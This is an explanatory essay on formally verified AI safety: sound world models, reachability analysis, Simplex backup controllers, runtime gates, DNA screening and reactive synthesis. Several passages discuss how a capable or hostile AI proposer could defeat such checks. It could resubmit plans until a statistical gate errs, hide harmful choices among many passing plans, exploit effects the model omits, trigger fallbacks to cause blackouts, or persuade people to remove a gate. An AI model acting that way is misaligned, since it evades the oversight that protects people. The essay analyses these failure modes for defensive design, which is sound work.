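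In the new thesis, Ammann concedes that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", because the state spaces are too large and the dynamics too entangled for techniques designed around hand-written programs. Physical systems remain a later goal of the programme, which is due to end in 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory teams that are developing languages for sound models of many domains, but somebody still has to fill in the details of each domain. One first-phase team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains in order to model them.

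### Coarse models that are still sound

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the use of approximate models. A model can be correct that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. For a safety proof, it matters more that everything in the model is true than that it is exact.

Suppose the battery starts at 22.5 degrees and charging heats it by at most 1.2 degrees a minute. It can safely charge for 22 whole minutes, after which it is at most 48.9 degrees. If engineers cautiously assume 1.5 degrees a minute instead, their model is a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything the real battery can do. Under this model, the longest permitted charge is 18 minutes. The gatekeeper would reject a 20-minute charge, which wastes capacity but causes no harm, even though the battery would reach at most 46.5 degrees.

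If the engineers used the average heating rate of, say, 1.0 degrees a minute, their predictions would be closer to the truth on a typical day. But the model would be unsound, because it would allow a 27-minute charge that would heat the battery to 54.9 degrees on the worst days.

The verifier also has to cover every temperature in a range, and there are infinitely many. It can divide the range into intervals and treat all the temperatures in an interval alike. Dividing each of d variables into 100 intervals gives 100^d cells, which is 10^6 for three variables and 10^12 for six. This is the same state explosion that occurs in model checking. With ten intervals per variable, six variables need only 10^6 cells, but the coarser model makes the verifier reject many more safe plans.

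With ten intervals between 0 and 100 degrees, the battery starts somewhere in the interval from 20 to 30. The verifier has to allow for 30, so after one minute the battery could be at 31.2. That is in the next interval, so the verifier now has to allow for 40. After two minutes it has to allow for 50, and after three for 60. It can't approve a charge of more than two minutes. The table shows what finer intervals achieve:

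| Intervals per variable | Width of each | Longest charge approved | Cells for three variables | Cells for six variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 degrees | 2 minutes | 10^3 | 10^6 |
| 100 | 1 degree | 13 minutes | 10^6 | 10^12 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 degrees | 22 minutes | 10^9 | 10^18 |

The loss is large because the verifier rounds up after every step. With intervals of one degree, for example, it counts a rise of 1.2 degrees each minute as two degrees.

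### Computing what a system can reach

Most tools for continuous systems avoid such grids. They compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from its possible starting states, and check that it includes no bad ones. Many machines are hybrid systems, in which quantities change smoothly but the rules governing that change sometimes switch. For instance, a room's temperature changes smoothly while a thermostat switches the heater on and off.

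No algorithm can determine for every hybrid system whether it will reach a bad state. The usual proof shows that such a system can simulate a computer. A machine with two counters can run any program if it can add one to a counter, subtract one and test for zero. A hybrid system can store the number n as 2^−n litres of water in a one-litre tank, so a full tank means 0, a half-full tank means 1 and a quarter-full tank means 2.

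To add one, the system halves the amount of water. It drains the tank at one litre a minute while filling a second at half a litre a minute, and stops when the first is empty. To subtract one, it doubles the amount by filling the second tank at two litres a minute instead.

If the bad state is "the program has finished", an algorithm that could always tell whether a hybrid system reaches a bad state could also tell whether any given program eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. In 1995 Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed that an algorithm can answer the reachability question for certain restricted hybrid systems, but that no algorithm can do so for slightly more general ones.

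But the tank computer depends on perfect precision. After 85 additions, the tank would have to hold less than one molecule of water. Sicun Gao, Edmund Clarke and others later showed that an algorithm can check safety if it checks only a fixed time ahead and is allowed to raise an alarm whenever a small disturbance could make the system unsafe. The undecidability result therefore rules out a tool that works for every hybrid system, but it doesn't show that a real battery is impossible to check. Even with the time limit and the extra alarms, the computation can take far too long.

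In practice, difficulty depends heavily on how the variables interact. In a linear system, each variable changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the variables. Tools can represent a set of states as a simple shape, described for example by a centre point and a list of directions in which the set extends. With six variables and 12 directions, this takes 78 numbers instead of 10^12 cells. The tools then use ordinary matrix arithmetic to compute how the shape changes over time. Such tools have handled a model of part of the International Space Station with 270 variables. In 2019 Stanley Bak and colleagues analysed linear systems with up to a billion variables, which they could do because only a few combinations of the variables mattered to the question.

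Nonlinear systems bend the shape, so the tool has to enclose it in a larger, simpler one, and the excess can build up at each step. The standard nonlinear problems in ARCH, an annual competition for these tools, have mostly had about a dozen variables or fewer, including a quadrotor with 12. Switches can also multiply the cases the tool has to follow. If a cooling fan starts at 40 degrees and the computed set runs from 39 to 41, the tool has to follow one case with the fan on and another with it off. Twenty such splits could produce about a million cases. The tool can merge them, but that widens the set and makes false alarms more likely.

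A national power grid has thousands of nonlinear parts that affect one another. For systems like this, Ammann's thesis proposes certificates that an AI system learns through training. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a number calculated from the state of the system that never rises as the system runs. Take two quantities x and y that change at the rates −x + y and −x − y, and let V be x² + y². The rate of change of V is

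2x(−x + y) + 2y(−x − y) = −2(x² + y²),

which is never positive. A system that starts with V at or below 1 therefore stays there forever. The proof takes one line of algebra and needs neither a grid nor a time limit.

Where nobody can find a suitable formula, engineers can train a neural network to serve as the certificate. Ammann describes such certificates as far easier to check than to find. But the verifier still has to confirm that the network's output never rises anywhere in the relevant region, which is itself a neural-network verification problem. The related invariants in the 2026 neural-network competition covered control tasks with only two to six state variables, so it isn't yet clear that learned certificates will work for systems as large as a power grid.

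### Whether the model matches the world

A certificate can be correct for a model that describes the world inaccurately. Andrew Dickson makes this objection in an essay on the limits of formal verification, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that bugs in its code would not make the onboard software fail. They had no proof about the landing, and a short circuit could still have made the software fail. Dickson argues that engineers would also need detailed measurements of the starting conditions to prove something about a physical outcome, and that at best they would get guarantees over short periods.

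Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one method among several. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he objects that a developer with a proof based on a world model still has to convince others that the model matches reality, parts of which nobody understands. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

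Ammann replies to Dickson that a sound model doesn't need complete measurements, because it can start from a range of possible values. If the battery's thermometer is accurate to within half a degree, the verifier can assume the battery starts at 23 degrees instead of 22.5. The battery may still charge for 22 minutes.

This works less well when small errors grow quickly. Suppose engineers know an object's position to within a millimetre, and the uncertainty doubles every second. After ten seconds it is about a metre. Measuring the position a thousand times more accurately would delay this by only about ten seconds. The model would remain sound, but its bounds would soon be too wide to prove anything useful.

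Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for domains that scientists understand well and that chaos doesn't dominate. She excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out. Suppose each of a million households has a 10 percent chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute. If they act independently, about 100,000 kettles will be on, and the number will rarely differ from this by more than 1,000. But many households may put the kettle on at the same time, such as at half-time in a football match, and a sound model of the electricity grid has to allow for that.

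Ammann agrees that proofs may be practical only over short periods, but thinks they would still be useful. Operators could verify a plan for the next hour, then measure again and verify the next one. If a new proof isn't ready in time, a simple backup controller can take over. Shorter plans are easier to verify but require more frequent proofs, so part of the verification work recurs for as long as the machine runs.

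Short periods also reduce the risk from errors in the model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in 1,000, this minimum is 94 percent for 60 steps but 37 percent for 1,000. Verifying again every 60 steps doesn't remove the risk if each new proof uses the same faulty model, so the operators also need a way to notice the fault.

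For this, Ammann would add a monitor that compares sensor readings with the model's predictions while the machine runs. If the battery heats up by more than 1.2 degrees in a minute, the model is wrong and charging should stop. Suppose the monitor takes a reading every minute, and a fault begins when the battery is at 44 degrees. If the fault heats the battery by three degrees a minute, the next reading is 47 and the monitor stops the charge in time. If it heats the battery by eight degrees a minute, the next reading is 52, which is too late. The monitor therefore depends on its own assumption about how quickly a fault can heat the battery.

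Ammann's example of a successful simple model comes from a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann notes that it has no proven limit on its error, so the example shows that simple models can be useful, but not that they are sound.

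She responds to the complaint about moving the problem by saying that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that others can inspect them. This largely concedes Hatfield-Dodds's point. No proof can establish that charging never heats the battery by more than 1.2 degrees a minute, so engineers have to support that claim with physics and measurement. Still, moving the problem can make it much smaller, because the engineers can investigate the heating rate once and then use the result to check thousands of charging plans. The benefit is greatest when the model is simple compared with the plans, and there may be no benefit in a field where nobody knows which effects to include.

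### When a better planner needs a finer model

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are less complex than a good player's strategy. A referee can use the same rule book for a beginner and for the strongest program. If world models are like rule books, the effort they require depends on the domain, not on the capability of the system being verified.

The researchers also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out plans complicated enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is plausible, but a capable system's knowledge of the world may exist only in its weights, where people can't audit it. Turning that knowledge into a model that experts can read is a separate task, and it could continue to require a lot of human work.

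The comparison with chess also fails because a machine can affect things that its world model leaves out, whereas a chess program can only make moves within the rules. Suppose the battery releases a little flammable gas whenever charging starts. Human operators charge it once a night, so the gas never builds up and nobody includes it in the model. A better planner earns more by starting and stopping hundreds of times a day as electricity prices change. The gatekeeper approves every charge, with a valid proof that the battery will stay below 50 degrees, while the building fills with gas.

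Both the specification and the model have to change to prevent this. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the AI system is good at planning, because a measure that tracks harm in normal conditions may stop tracking it once a system optimises for that measure. A world model tested only on ordinary plans may fail in the same way. Adding the gas concentration as a variable with 100 intervals would multiply the number of cells by 100.

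A sound model can sometimes prevent such surprises without the extra detail. If engineers have measured the heating rate only for charges at least an hour apart, the model should treat any temperature as possible after a shorter gap. The verifier then has to reject the plan with hundreds of charges. The missing detail costs the owner the extra profit instead of causing an accident, and the owner has to decide whether that profit would pay for a finer model. But this works only for quantities in the specification. If nobody has written a requirement about gas, the verifier won't reject a plan for producing it.

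Ammann describes another defence, mainly against an AI system that hides something harmful in an otherwise correct answer. The gatekeeper can require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can either give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. If 1,024 plans would pass the check, the system controls up to ten bits by choosing among them, and it could choose the one plan with a harmful side effect that the model leaves out. For the battery, engineers could require the cheapest safe plan and add a rule for breaking ties. But the verifier would need a proof that no cheaper safe plan exists, which can be much harder to find than a proof that one plan is safe. Ammann would also accept a weaker rule that limits the number of bits.

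She proposes the design only for systems that may be too dangerous to interact with directly but can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. No model based on known physics would be reliably sound against a system that could do so.

Below that level, the detail a model needs depends mostly on what the proposer can affect. If a planner can only switch a charger on and off, at least an hour apart, the same model is adequate however capable the planner is. If it can also set electricity prices, send out repair crews and advise the people who run the grid, the model has to cover markets and human behaviour, which adds variables. With 100 intervals per variable, going from three variables to six multiplies the number of cells by a million. Owners have a reason to give better planners this wider control, because extra ability earns the most there.

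## Backup controllers and the checking of limited properties

Engineers can avoid much of this extra modelling by proving less about each plan. If they can show that a simpler controller could still bring the machine to safety after the planner's next action, they don't have to predict everything the planner will do. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture.

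A Simplex system pairs an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified with a backup controller simple enough to verify. A decision module lets the advanced controller act only while the backup could still recover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design to limit the authority of learned controllers, though the design does not make the controllers themselves verifiable.

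In the original version, engineers work out in advance every state from which the backup can recover. Standard methods do this when the machine's equations and safety limits are linear, but there is no direct method for nonlinear machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, instead check one concrete plan each time the machine acts. They call this black-box because it uses no information about how either controller works internally.

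### One step at a time

Before the machine starts, the decision module needs one plan that is safe to follow forever, such as staying parked. Four steps then repeat:

1. The advanced controller proposes the next command.
2. The backup controller extends that command into a full plan, ending in a state where the machine can safely remain.
3. The decision module simulates the plan in the world model and checks that it is safe throughout.
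4. If the plan passes, the module stores it in place of the old one and carries out its first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the old plan.

The module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, so it always has a plan that is safe from the machine's current state, even if both controllers are faulty.

Suppose a van travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. Braking reduces its speed by 5 metres per second each second, so it needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. Every half second, the advanced controller proposes keeping the same speed, which uses up another 10 metres:

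| Time | Distance to lorry | Distance needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 65 m | 10 + 40 = 50 m | accept |
| 0.5 s | 55 m | 50 m | accept |
| 1 s | 45 m | 50 m | reject and brake |

After the rejection, the van follows the plan the module stored half a second earlier, which was to brake at this point. It stops 5 metres short of the lorry.

Each check covers only the next four and a half seconds. It doesn't have to predict the advanced controller's later proposals, because the module can reject those too. A ten-hour journey takes 72,000 of these short checks instead of one that covers the whole journey.

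The guarantee depends on the braking model. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 metres per second each second, the van needs 50 metres to stop and hits the lorry at about 6 metres per second. If engineers assumed wet roads everywhere, the module would reject the second proposal, and on a dry road the van would stop 15 metres short.

### Aircraft, a pendulum and a rover

Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16s that start evenly spaced around a circle and all head for the opposite side, so they would collide in the middle. For the backup they used neural networks from the ACAS Xu project, which its designers had built mainly for encounters between two aircraft. The required separation was 1,500 feet:

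| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own, but they pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. In another simulation, with 12 robots, the module rejected proposals ten times, and every robot still reached its target.

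Fifteen aircraft together have 240 state variables, far too many for a grid. But the module follows only one planned future and compares 105 pairs of aircraft at each moment. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of aircraft, not exponentially. For the warehouse with ten robots, the module would compare 45 pairs at each step instead of searching 10^20 joint states.

Simulating a single future is enough only if the model predicts exactly what will happen. If positions are uncertain or there are outside disturbances, the module has to compute reachable sets, meaning all the states the system could end up in. This took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with simple linear dynamics. The F-16 model is nonlinear, and Mehmood and colleagues simulated it without computing reachable sets, at about 55 times real speed per aircraft. At that rate, one processor could simulate about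 seven seconds ahead for 15 aircraft in the two seconds between commands, and several processors could share the work.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports a hardware test of Simplex in which a neural network with 769 parameters balanced a pendulum. The decision module combined the pendulum's angles and speeds into one number, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup is sure to recover. After a hard push, the backup took over, brought the number below 0.1 and handed control back. Calculating the number took less than 0.4 microseconds, whatever the size of the network.

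This experiment did not provide a full guarantee, however, because the module did not predict the pendulum's next state as it should have, and one bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out because time and computing resources were tight, their recovery region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their tests.

They also drove a rover along a corridor, with speed limits that tightened as it approached an obstacle. When they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a hacker, the limits slowed the rover near the walls and it finished the course. They had to set the limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor.

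Engineers now use the pattern more widely. *GURU* (2026) cites its use in flight control and spacecraft, and applies it to a hierarchy of AI agents, where a rules engine determines when a validated algorithm should take over. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) reports tests on a real platform with a controller trained by imitation. It notes that the method is less useful if engineers estimate the recovery region too cautiously, because the backup then takes over when it isn't needed. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the design from control to perception, which is how a machine detects what is around it. People can also supervise a learned controller directly, as they did when the US defence research agency tested an AI agent flying a modified F-16 (DARPA, 2026).

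### Proposers that try again

A proposer whose plan fails the check can submit another. If the check is sound, no number of attempts will get an unsafe plan through. But many checks are statistical. Suppose a learned model judges each proposal and wrongly accepts 5 percent of the unsafe ones. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the errors are independent and every proposal is unsafe, the chance of accepting one is 40 percent after ten attempts and 92 percent after 50. The proposer need not intend harm, since AI systems routinely generate many candidates and keep one that passes.

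Wan and colleagues prove that to limit this risk for every possible proposer, a gate must work out a whole set of permitted actions without relying on anything the proposer claims, and the probability that the set contains any unsafe action must be low. With such a gate, developers can retrain or replace the proposer without redoing the safety argument. The proposer must also have no other way to affect the machine. For example, a gate on a van's brakes and engine gives no protection if the proposer can persuade a mechanic to remove it.

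Poor sensors impose a limit that no gate can overcome. Suppose a van's sensors can't distinguish black ice from a dry road, and a certain speed is safe only when the road is dry. A gate that allows this speed on 90 percent of dry roads will also allow it on 90 percent of icy ones. In general, Wan and colleagues show that

α + β + δ ≥ 1,

where α is the largest acceptable probability that the gate permits something unsafe, β is the probability that it refuses a particular safe action, and δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0.3 and the gate refuses the safe speed only 10 percent of the time, α must be at least 0.6. Engineers can install better sensors or accept a lower speed on all roads, but a more capable AI system can't extract information that the sensors never recorded.

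### Shields and barrier functions

A shield similarly keeps a system with a finite number of states safe. Engineers compute in advance which actions leave the system in a state from which it can stay safe, and the shield blocks all others. For the two robots at the doorway, it would block one robot's "enter" action whenever the other is crossing. Computing the shield requires searching the state space, so it can run into state explosion, but using the shield afterwards takes little more than a table lookup.

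Control barrier functions suit quantities that change smoothly. Engineers choose a number h that is positive when the machine has safety margin left and zero at the limit. A filter then limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. For the van, h can be the distance to the lorry minus the braking distance. If h may fall by at most h metres per second, the van's acceleration at speed v can be at most

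5 × (h/v − 1).

At 20 metres per second and 65 metres from the lorry, h is 25, so the van may still accelerate at up to 1.25 metres per second squared. At 55 metres it has to brake at 1.25 or more, at 45 metres at 3.75 or more, and at 40 metres at the full 5. The filter changes each proposed command as little as possible, so the van slows gradually, whereas the Simplex module allowed full speed and then braked hard.

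Finding a suitable h is the difficult part because it must account for everything the machine can do. But engineers can keep the same h when they install a more capable planner.

### Limited properties of large programs

The same approach has worked for software. In the early 2000s Patrick Cousot and colleagues at the École normale supérieure in Paris built Astrée, a program that looks for run-time errors in C code, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. In November 2003 it proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no such errors. The flight-control software had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took an hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary PC with 300 megabytes of memory.

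Astrée uses abstract interpretation, which tracks ranges of values instead of individual ones. If x lies between 0 and 10, then x + 1 lies between 1 and 11, so dividing by x + 1 can't cause a division by zero. A range takes two numbers to store however many values it contains, so memory grows roughly with the number of variables rather than the number of states.

The drawback, as with other overapproximations, is false alarms. The expression x − x + 1 always equals 1, but an analyser that treats the two x's separately gets a range from −9 to 11. Because that range includes zero, the analyser warns that dividing by the expression could fail, although it never can. An early version of the analyser gave about 1,200 false alarms on the flight software. The researchers reduced this to 11 by tracking relationships between variables and modelling the digital filters such software uses.

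Once built, Astrée analysed about 1,650 lines a minute. The proof of the much smaller seL4 took 11 person-years, but it covers correct behaviour. Astrée checks only for run-time errors, and flight software without them could still move the wrong control surface. Airbus's code was also easier to analyse because it had no recursion and never requested memory while running.

DARPA's HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017, applied proofs of limited properties to vehicles, including a quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Engineers rebuilt critical software and used seL4 to separate the helicopter's flight controls from less trusted programs. In 2015 professional hackers started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer and spent six weeks trying to take it over, but they could not reach the flight controls.

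Most of the code in the less trusted part needed no proof, because the engineers relied on the separation to contain its bugs. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* credits HACMS with showing that formal methods can feasibly eliminate all exploitable bugs. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the proofs covered only some of the software and a failed attack doesn't show that every attack would fail. HACMS does show that engineers can protect a large system by verifying a small part of it, if they can identify the right part.

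### Whether limited properties prevent catastrophes

Many disasters have to pass through a state that engineers can describe in advance. Two trains can't collide head-on unless they are on the same stretch of track, so railway signals allow only one train at a time into each section. This works whether a driver is careless, drunk or malicious. Ammann similarly argues that with Simplex, engineers only have to specify which states a machine must stay out of, and that verifying that the backup could still recover is easier than verifying that a plan is safe in every sense.

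But a series of safe steps can add up to harm. A hospital pump might give doses that are harmless individually but deadly if a patient receives 20 in an hour. Engineers can prevent this by limiting the total dose per hour, as long as they know that the drug accumulates and every dose comes from the same pump. If there were two pumps, each could stay within its limit while the combined dose killed the patient. Wan and colleagues prove their result for a single gate, and note that the analysis would have to be redone for several gates on separate channels.

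Some harms have no known boundary. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so a program can't identify misinformation by checking whether each item is authentic.

A more capable advanced controller can also do more that the property doesn't rule out. A van that never hits anything can still block the entrance to a fire station. The controller can use the backup to do this, since it can stop the van at any moment by proposing something unsafe. This is mostly a nuisance with a van, but if the backup for a power grid disconnects customers to prevent a larger failure, a hostile controller could cause blackouts without any unsafe command getting through.

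Some machines have no safe fallback. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but an aeroplane has to keep flying. Mehmood and colleagues gave their F-16s an initial plan to circle forever, which counted as permanently safe only because the safety check left out fuel. They suggest that circling could give people time to intervene, so the fallback depends on someone being ready to help.

The backup can also limit how much a better planner achieves. If an AI system finds a way to run a power grid with half the usual reserve capacity, but the simple backup needs the full reserve to recover, the module has to reject the plan. Checking takes the same amount of work, but the owner loses the benefit of the more capable system. This gives the owner a reason to pay for a more complex backup, which takes more work to verify unless the black-box version can check the backup's plans one at a time.

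### Screening DNA for viral entry

DNA synthesis machines are a useful test of these arguments, because somebody could use one to make a dangerous virus. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", partly because nobody knows what much of human RNA does.

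Ammann replies that a safety check doesn't need to predict the course of an illness. A virus can't infect anyone unless it gets into a human cell. The check would therefore model how each protein the virus encodes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein could help the virus enter, the machine could make the DNA.

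This is far less work than simulating a body. The virus that causes Covid-19 has about 29 proteins, and human cells have roughly 2,900 kinds of surface protein, which gives about 84,000 pairs. If each pair took an hour of processor time, a figure invented for illustration, 1,000 processors would finish in three and a half days.

But proteins also work together. Herpes simplex needs several of its own proteins to enter a cell, and HIV uses two human ones. Checking every pair of viral proteins against every pair of human ones would mean 1.7 billion combinations, or about 195 years on the same processors. The check could avoid this search by rejecting any DNA whose proteins bind to a human cell, on the assumption that viruses have to bind before they enter. Ammann acknowledges that this test is too broad because it would also reject useful drugs, and that even the narrower test would rule out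 some helpful gene therapies.

The check also leaves out other kinds of harm. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) considers the design of toxins as well as new and modified viruses, and a toxin can poison people without any virus entering a cell. Dickson mentions DNA inserted directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A virus that destroyed crops could also pass the check. If viral entry were blocked, a more capable designer could turn to any of these.

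The choice of property therefore determines both the work and the protection:

| Property | What the checker has to model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The DNA doesn't match a listed pathogen | the list and rules for a match | new pathogens |
| No protein could help a virus enter a human cell | interactions between proteins | toxins, gene editing, crop diseases |
| The DNA could never harm anyone | bodies, ecosystems and how people use the DNA | nothing, if the model is right |

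A commenter on Dickson's post objects that he attacks the most demanding version of the proposals, which also include machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is a fair point about feasibility, but a list of known pathogens offers little protection against an AI system that can design new ones.

As further defences, Ammann proposes a library of antibodies against proteins that could help a virus enter cells, machines that will not make any such protein if no antibody could work against it, and a system to monitor the environment for these threats. Ammann concedes that this is too hard at present but expects AI to help.

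A DNA synthesis machine has a much better fallback than an aircraft, because it can always refuse an order. But a customer could still buy harmless-looking fragments from several suppliers and join them. The suppliers could prevent this only by sharing their records or by checking what the fragments could form when combined. With 1,000 fragments on record, there are about a billion ways to join three different ones in order.

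## Controllers and code generated from specifications

In synthesis, an engineer writes a specification and software generates a system that meets it, whereas a DNA screen or a backup controller has to deal with whatever design somebody submits. The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem for circuits in 1957.

### A game against the environment

A controller keeps responding to inputs it doesn't choose, so synthesis tools treat building one as a game between the system and its environment. At each step the environment picks the inputs, then the system picks the outputs. The system wins if the whole endless run satisfies the specification. A strategy that wins against every possible sequence of inputs is a correct controller. If no such strategy exists, no controller can meet the specification.

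One example is an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two clients may use a shared connection. It can serve at most one waiting client per clock tick, and it must serve every request in the same tick or the next. A client is idle, new (it has just asked and can wait one more tick) or urgent (the arbiter must serve it now).

To solve the game by hand, start from the situations in which the arbiter has lost and work backwards. If both clients are urgent, it can't serve both in time. It can get into this situation without breaking a rule first only by serving nobody when both clients are new, so it must never do that. Leaving out mirror images, this gives a complete strategy:

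| Client 1 | Client 2 | Winning choice |
|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | serve nobody |
| idle | new | serve client 2 or nobody |
| idle | urgent | serve client 2 |
| new | new | serve either |
| new | urgent | serve client 2 |
| urgent | urgent | none, but the arbiter never gets here |

With three clients and the same deadline, the environment wins by sending three requests at once, because two clients are then urgent at the next tick. The specification is therefore unrealizable, and the engineer can see why from the environment's winning strategy. The engineer could allow one more tick of waiting or add an assumption that three requests never arrive together.

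Early researchers missed this difference. Amir Pnueli, who brought temporal logic into computer science, recalls in *Synthesis of Designs* (2006) that around 1981 Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson both considered a specification realizable if some run satisfied it. The three-client specification would pass that test, since it is satisfied when the clients happen to make their requests one at a time.

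### How hard the game is

Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from linear temporal logic (LTL) is 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time grows roughly as 2 to the power 2^n, where n is the length of the formula. Each extra unit of length squares this number, so it rises from about 1.8 × 10^19 for n = 6 to about 3.4 × 10^38 for n = 7.

One exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and tracks whether it satisfies the formula. This automaton may guess what happens later. That works for checking a finished system, but a controller has to act before later inputs arrive. The tool therefore has to convert the automaton into one that never guesses, which can add the second exponential.

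Synthesis is harder than checking a finished system against an LTL formula, which is only PSPACE-complete. This is a theorem, so no future algorithm can overturn it, whereas the exponential time hypothesis is a conjecture. *Reactive Synthesis* calls complexity a common argument against the whole approach, but the complexity result describes the worst case among all formulas of a given length, and many useful specifications, such as the arbiter's, have small controllers.

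Engineers can also restrict the kinds of specifications they write. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced a fragment of LTL called GR(1), for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". Its central formula requires each of n guarantees about the system to hold infinitely often if each of m assumptions about the environment does. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) shows that solving the resulting game between system and environment takes on the order of m × n × N² steps, where N is the number of states and each step handles a whole set of states at once. This avoids the exponential blow-ups of general LTL synthesis, partly because engineers supply the deterministic automata themselves, but N can still grow exponentially with the number of variables in the specification.

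Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that synthesis is undecidable in general for several controllers that each receive only some of the inputs. In outline, the argument uses two controllers that can't communicate. The environment sends each one a step number, and each must output the contents of a computer's memory after that many steps. The outputs must match if the numbers are the same, and if the numbers are 7 and 8, the second output must follow from the first by one step of the program. Neither controller receives the other's number, so both have to simulate the computer faithfully. If the specification also forbids the computer to halt, suitable controllers exist only if its program runs forever, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

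Warehouse robots that each decide from their own sensors could run into this problem. A central program that receives every robot's position avoids it, but requires solving one much larger game.

### An arbiter for a real bus

AMBA is a standard from the chip designer Arm for connecting the parts of a chip. One of its buses lets up to 16 devices, called masters, start transfers, and an arbiter decides which goes next. Bloem and colleagues specified the arbiter with four assumptions and eleven guarantees, several of which apply to each master separately.

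Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. If the time kept growing by a factor of 14 for every two masters, the full 16 would take nearly six months. This extrapolation is rough because the growth was uneven, with ten masters taking less time than nine. Checking that a winning strategy existed took only a small part of the time. Most of it went into constructing the strategy, particularly reordering the decision diagrams to keep them small.

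For ten masters, the generated circuit was about a hundred times as large as a handwritten one and too complicated to modify easily. The handwritten arbiter stayed almost the same size regardless of the number of masters, presumably because an engineer can write one general rule, whereas the tool solved a separate game for each number.

The specification also took considerable work. Arm's standard left many points open, and Arm's help desk found errors in a draft. A later study, *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from formal specification*, found that the first formal specification still lacked important assumptions. Adding them made synthesis faster and the circuit smaller. By 2016 researchers could synthesise the arbiter efficiently, according to *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis*.

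Specifications that make guarantees depend on assumptions also have a loophole. Suppose a lift must serve every floor and never hold its doors open for more than a minute, provided that its doors keep closing. A lift that holds its doors open forever meets this specification, because the requirements apply only if the doors keep closing. Bloem and colleagues close this loophole with a stricter reading, in which the system must obey its step-by-step rules for as long as the environment obeys its own.

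### Learned guidance and language models

Recent tools avoid building most of the game. *SemML* (2025) describes a tool that uses machine learning to choose which part to explore first. To show that one player wins, the tool counts every unexplored state as a loss for that player. If the player still wins, the result is certain, so a poor choice by the learned model only slows the tool down.

*SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) reports tests of a new version of SemML on problems from SYNTCOMP, the field's annual competition. All four tools tested solved the same 924 of the 1,585 problems within ten seconds, and no tool solved another 128 within half an hour, so only the remaining 530 or so problems separate the tools.

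In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues instead gave the specification to a language model and asked for a circuit that satisfied it, or for a winning strategy for the environment if no such circuit could exist. A model checker then tested the answer and returned a counterexample if the answer was wrong.

| Method | Source of the guarantee | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ltlsynt, winner of SYNTCOMP 2025 | the algorithm | 1,297 of 1,586 |
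| SemML 2.0 | the algorithm | 1,375 of 1,585 |
| GPT-5.5, first attempt | the model checker | 1,392 of 1,586 |
| GPT-5.5, after up to two counterexamples | the model checker | 1,467 of 1,586 |

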